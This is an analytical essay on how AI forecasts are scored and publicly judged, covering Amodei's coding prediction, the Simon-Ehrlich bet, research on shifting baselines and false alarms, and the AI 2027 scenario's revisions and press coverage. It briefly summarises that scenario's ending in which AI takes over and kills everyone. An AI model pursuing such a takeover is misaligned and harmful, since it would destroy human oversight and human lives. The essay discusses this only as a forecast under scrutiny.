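In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026.

Taken literally, this forecast is a claim about use, and it was wrong for the industry as a whole. The software-analytics firm DX, with data from about 135,000 developers, estimated that AI had written 22 percent of the code that teams accepted in late 2025 and about 27 percent in early 2026. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant, and in October 2025 he said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If "I think we will be there" means a probability of 70 percent, the Brier penalty is 0.49 for the whole industry and 0.09 for Anthropic alone.

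The claim about capability looks better. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model fixed about 75 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from open-source software. Such a model can probably write most routine code when told what to write. Limited use by developers, limited trust in the tools, and the time it took to check the results held the share down. A forecaster who predicts use from capability has to forecast those delays as well.

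Amodei gave no date for job losses, so nobody can score that prediction. In the same conversation, he expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do until AI eventually took over those tasks too. The share of code AI writes would not show whether programmers had lost their jobs. If a programmer writes 100 lines as before and an AI system adds 900, AI is writing 90 percent of the code and the programmer still has a full-time job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found something close to this on GitHub, with far more code but only modestly more finished software.

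### The bet on metal prices

In both cases the closing date was part of the prediction. The closing date of a bet can decide who wins. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned that population growth would exhaust the world's resources, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would make resources cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would.

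The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet the metals lost more than half their real value. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. People have cited the result ever since as proof that the pessimists were wrong.

Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), using every ten-year window between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won more than 60 percent of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The bet began near the top of a price boom, which favoured Simon.

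The rerun doesn't vindicate Ehrlich either. Its windows overlap, so a single boom affects many of them, and the period contains only about eleven separate decades. A fair coin tossed eleven times would land heads at least seven times 27 percent of the time. Metal prices were also a proxy for scarcity, and they move with wars, recessions and mining investment too. The bet had a clear outcome, a fixed date and an agreed measure, but it was still weak evidence of which man understood the world better.

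People who bet on AI's effects can reduce this kind of luck by settling in yearly instalments. Suppose a believer beats a sceptic if the employment shortfall reaches 4 points, and the harm follows the S-curve that reaches half of its 10 points in year five. The sceptic wins everything if they settle once in year four, and the believer wins everything if they settle once in year six. With ten equal instalments, the sceptic wins the first four and the believer the last six.

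## How sudden and gradual framings change public verdicts

Unlike bets, most predictions about AI come without rules for deciding who was right, so the public decides, and people tend to go by what they have noticed and by whether the forecaster named a date. Psychologists and climate scientists have measured several of these habits, but almost none of their research concerns AI. It deals with frozen lakes, heart operations and tornadoes, so it can suggest how people will judge AI predictions but not how strong the effect will be.

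### Noticing a slow change

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran experiments with 799 people to test whether the choice of chart affects how much change people see. In the main experiment, each participant saw the history of a fictional town, either as a curve of winter temperatures or as a record of the years when the lake froze. The two charts showed equally strong trends. People who saw the lake record rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher (95 percent interval 0.26 to 0.54). With an effect of that size, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the curve group about 61 percent of the time.

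*Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift and agreed more closely on the year it happened. The researchers call this an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual.

The experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth. Dramatic displays can make people's judgments less accurate. Participants in *Know Your Stripes?*, a study of charts that show each year's temperature as a coloured stripe, gave estimates of warming well above the historical record. Those seeing such a chart for the first time gave even higher estimates.

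Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how people outside the laboratory get used to a change. Among 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, they counted those about the weather in each county and week. People commented more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But once a county had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer drew extra comment. Comment on unusual heat faded faster, although that estimate is less precise.

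People still minded extreme temperatures. Even after five to ten years, their tweets on other subjects were gloomier in such weather.

Moore and colleagues concluded that people compare the weather with what they experienced two to eight years earlier. If people judged a gradual harm this way, and gave each of those years equal weight, their baseline would be five years old on average. A harm that grew by 1 point a year would then look like a 5-point harm in both year ten and year twenty, when the true totals were 10 and 20.

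Other research suggests the same, though results vary widely. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a review of studies that compare generations, reports that among fishers in Italy, the youngest generation named over 80 percent fewer depleted species than the oldest. Some other studies in the review found almost no difference between generations, and older people may misremember how good things were.

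People can also stop remarking on a change and still believe in it. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that Moore and colleagues did not test whether the decline in comments affected people's views on climate change, which depend heavily on politics.

### Judging the forecaster

People also judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate choices such as a doctor's decision to give a man with heart trouble an operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the same decision more highly if they learned the patient had survived. Other researchers repeated the experiment online with nearly 700 people and found the bias again, even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

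In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that people similarly treat any probability above 50 percent as a claim that the event will happen. If a meteorologist gives a 70 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, people call the forecast wrong, though three in ten such days should be dry.

How a forecaster words a probability affects how people judge the forecaster. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark had people read an expert's forecast, told them that the less likely outcome had happened, and asked how credible the expert was. The expert lost the least credibility when the forecast gave the probability as a number instead of a word such as "unlikely". *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought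 less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave probabilities or ranges. Forecasters who fear that giving probabilities will make them look weak are probably mistaken.

### Whether false alarms reduce trust

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricane evacuations in 1996 and found little sign that earlier false alarms had discouraged people from leaving.

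In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. People who had received more false alarms followed the advice less often, but the effect was small. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

A tornado warning can be checked within an hour or so, and the next one may come the same month, so residents can learn how often warnings fail. A warning about AI may take ten years to check, and the public has few earlier ones to compare it with. People could therefore give each visible miss too much weight.

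Researchers could test these habits directly on AI forecasts at low cost. They could describe the same job losses to one group as a dated scenario and to another as a slow trend, show both groups the same news, and ask whether the forecaster had been right. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the lake experiment would take about 98 people per group, and detecting an effect half that size would take about 392.

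### Two verdicts on the data so far

In July 2026, a Fortune headline said that Amodei "was wrong", although his forecast of job losses still had almost four years to run. The headline left out a qualification in Lichtenberg's article, which added "at least not yet" to the finding by McCrory, the Anthropic economist, that AI had had no significant effect.

Lichtenberg's reason for not waiting was that if employers were replacing entry-level staff at the pace Amodei had described, unemployment in exposed occupations should already have risen relative to other occupations. A loss this gradual might not show up that early, though a steep enough one would. Losing half of a group's jobs evenly over five years means losing about 0.8 percent of the original jobs each month. On Meng and Chen's assumptions about how many displaced workers become unemployed, that would raise the group's unemployment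 rate by about half a percentage point, and they estimate that Anthropic's method cannot detect a gap smaller than about 1 point. Entry-level staff are also only part of the exposed workforce, so the gap between all exposed workers and the rest would be even smaller.

The other verdict is in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* (October 2025), which found a stable labour market over the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. It says AI's trajectory "more closely resembles" Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of "AI as normal technology" than the rapid takeoff in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025.

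Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while *AI 2027* puts its upheaval in 2027. Both views implied a stable labour market in August 2025, so the data could hardly favour either.

The team's own reasoning supports waiting. They noted that computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces, and said their method was like one that might miss a small fire on a stove but would notice a burning house. *AI 2027* does not predict disruption large enough for such a method to notice until two years after they looked. They added that the picture could change at any point, and that it was too soon to know how disruptive AI would be.

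### What *AI 2027* forecast

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* as a story told in dated instalments. In the story, AI agents take over all coding and then AI research during 2027, and by the end of that year they reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of the best humans. In one ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

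Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. When the writing began, the timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median date. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and the medians of Lifland and a third co-author, Thomas Larsen, were both 2031.

The team considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year. A forecaster can hold that view and still think a date after 2027 is more likely overall, because they spread a lot of probability thinly over the 2030s and 2040s. By these three forecasters' own odds, the scenario would probably turn out to be too fast.

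The table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

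| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates moved later for nine months and then about halfway back. The forecasters attributed the April change to faster progress in AI coding than they had expected. Both forecasters had made much larger changes before anyone outside the field was paying attention. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

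#### Their own grades

AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, against a forecast of 85. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

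The 65 percent figure depends on how the group averaged the results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. Taking the median of the individual predictions instead gives 84 percent. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin around December 2027, and at 84 percent around May 2027, seven months earlier.

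In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It also listed errors. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey the group had chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase, which the group called its biggest predictive error. These errors were about society rather than technology, a pattern Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They called its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its social predictions were mostly wrong. Predictions about jobs, trust and power are social too, so a good record on technical milestones is weak support for them.

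The grading is more open than most, but the graders had a stake in the result. They also admitted in February that at the end of 2026 it would probably still be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

#### How the press covered the changes

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had retreated from his earlier AI forecast. The Guardian's story, which also appeared as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that fully autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and that 2034 was the new horizon for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "doomsayer" who was rethinking humanity's end.

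According to the group, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the *Washington Post* had compared the year previously judged most likely with the new median, and had treated a date calculated from Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

The Guardian mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a later date. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old median forecasts prominently. Readers were also likely to remember the year in the title. In the discussion under a repost of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a team member wrote that they had contacted all the publications and that only one had replied, denying that anything was wrong.

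When forecasters moved their dates closer in April, a small site, AI Productivity, reported it in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). We would need to count all the coverage of both changes to show that the press prefers reporting moves to later dates over moves to earlier ones.

### Dates that slip and baselines that move

When a forecast names a date, reporters can write that the forecaster was wrong once that date passes, whatever the odds were. Suppose a forecaster gives a 35 percent chance that AI will automate coding by the end of 2027, and an observer equally trusts this forecaster and someone who says it will never happen. If 2027 passes without it, the observer's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50 to 39 percent. A reader who remembers only "AI 2027" will think the forecast was refuted and lose all trust in the forecaster.

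Revising a forecast makes this worse. When a forecaster publishes a new median every few months, the press can report a retreat each time the date moves back. Forecasters who never update avoid this coverage, so the public ends up penalising regular updating, the habit that makes a forecaster worth listening to.

A prediction of gradual harm usually has no date, so there is no particular day on which to judge it, and people compare each new figure with a recent one. If employers cut junior hiring by 2 percent a year for ten years, each annual fall would look normal. A critic could correctly say every year that nothing unusual had happened, even though hiring would fall by 18 percent in total.

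The lack of a date helps people who expect no upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and many users were disappointed. Readers had given them credit for an outcome they had not predicted, and in a guide to AI as Normal Technology, the pair told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that social effects will be slow even if AI's abilities grow quickly, because companies and institutions take time to adapt. Neither a weak product nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their argument.

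Narayanan and Kapoor also refuse to write dated scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They think longer scenarios are meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence. Their refusal fits their view, but it leaves observers with little to check for years, while the other side publishes something to check every quarter.

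### Cases that do not fit

A forecast that names a date is more likely to be judged too early, and the verdict can be favorable as well as harsh. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind schedule. Those predictions looked only a few months ahead, and their accuracy was almost no evidence about whether AI would take over AI research in 2027.

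Some early signs of gradual harm look alarming. The employment gap for young workers widened slowly, without any single event to mark it, yet Axios was already describing a jobs crisis in September 2025. Public alarm may depend more on a ready explanation and a striking group of victims than on the speed of the change.

People can also score forecasts of slow harm constantly. Climate scientists compare each year with a fixed reference period, so their results do not depend on what people remember. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) projected decades of mounting strain on the world's resources, followed by a rather sudden decline in population and industry during the twenty-first century. Its projections were numerical, so in 2008 the physicist Graham Turner could compare the slow build-up with 30 years of data. Critics had already declared the book wrong before its projected decline was due, because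 the world had not run out of oil or metals by the 1990s. They took that date from a table of known reserves, not from the book's main projections.

These cases suggest that the type of harm matters less than whether someone has published a number, a date and a fixed baseline. Forecasts of sudden harm usually include a date, while forecasts of gradual harm usually lack all three.

### Whether to sound a dated alarm

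Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that premature warnings that AGI was imminent have done real damage. He says they gave AI companies free publicity, helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation, and drew attention away from fraud and fake pornography. He fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. He still takes the risk seriously and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would be little time to prepare.

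The tornado evidence gives this worry some support. The claim that the warnings sped up AI development is much harder to establish, because nobody knows how much investors and governments would have spent without them. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock's view that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". It is too early to say that of forecasts whose dates haven't arrived, and it poorly describes technical predictions where progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the forecast speed.

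Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future is useful even if that future is unlikely. Vague warnings are also harder to refute, so punishing forecasters for every missed date would push them towards words like "could" and "soon". The wording studies suggest that forecasters should keep the date and add the probability, in the title if possible.

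#### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Another defence is that a warning may not come true because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Later simulations by Paul Newman and colleagues suggested that two thirds of the ozone would have been lost by 2065 without regulation. A critic who looked only at the surviving ozone would conclude that the chemists had exaggerated.

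The same defence is weaker for the millennium bug. Programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy and South Korea either, although they had spent far less. The comparison is imperfect because those countries also used software that firms elsewhere had repaired. Claims that a warning worked need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, as do claims that AI destroyed jobs.

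The *AI 2027* team may soon want to use this defence. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries. If governments did this and superintelligence had not arrived by 2035, the team could credit its warnings for the delay. Vance reading the scenario is not evidence that the warnings worked, because a warning can't have prevented anything unless a government acted differently.

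Since August 2026 the group's forecasts have applied only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer than before, when some of the team allowed for a slowdown and others did not. But it also gives the group a way to excuse a failed forecast, as "without intervention" does for Amodei, because almost any new regulation might count as a slowdown. The group could prevent this by listing in advance which policies would postpone the forecast, and by how many months.

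Others have tried to make dated forecasts easier to judge fairly. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI precisely, estimates its chance of coming true on time at about 6 percent, and recommends intermediate predictions that would show earlier whether it was on course. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would change each grade. The "too early" grade removes much of the pressure to declare a prediction right or wrong.

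### What would tell the two views apart

Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen tried to settle some of this together. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, they and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology".

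Both sides agreed that AI might beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". By strong AGI they meant AI that can do almost everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. A quiet labour market or a record benchmark score before 2029 is therefore weak evidence for one view over the other, and so is the Brookings verdict.

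Both sides agreed that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, by about the end of 2035. Ten years without strong AGI would settle less, because the *AI 2027* side thought it only more likely than not in that time. If that means 60 percent, an observer who starts with equal trust in both sides should lower their trust in the *AI 2027* side from 50 to 29 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would be ahead, but the argument could continue.

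They promised to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures earlier, and their disagreements suggest some. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments could test the first claim every year with Brier scores, provided that both sides agree in advance which human teams to include and which tools they may use. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. Applying that test would require a definition of "fairly general".

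The automation of AI research may offer the earliest clear test. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects AI to begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think the field is nowhere near such a loop, but concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if one happens.

The *AI 2027* side now tracks how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In the August 2026 update, Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times and estimated that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. On those figures, the speed-up should reach about 10 times by the end of 2027 and 20 times in about May 2028. Kokotajlo thinks that at 20 times a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. If the August speed-up was only 1.04 times, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, it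 would reach 20 times around April 2030 at the same rate of growth.

Staff surveys are a poor basis for this test because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Companies would need to time programmers on randomly chosen tasks with and without AI, and publish the results. If they started now and the speed-up was still below 2x at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the fast forecast, eight years before the joint statement's ten-year period ends.
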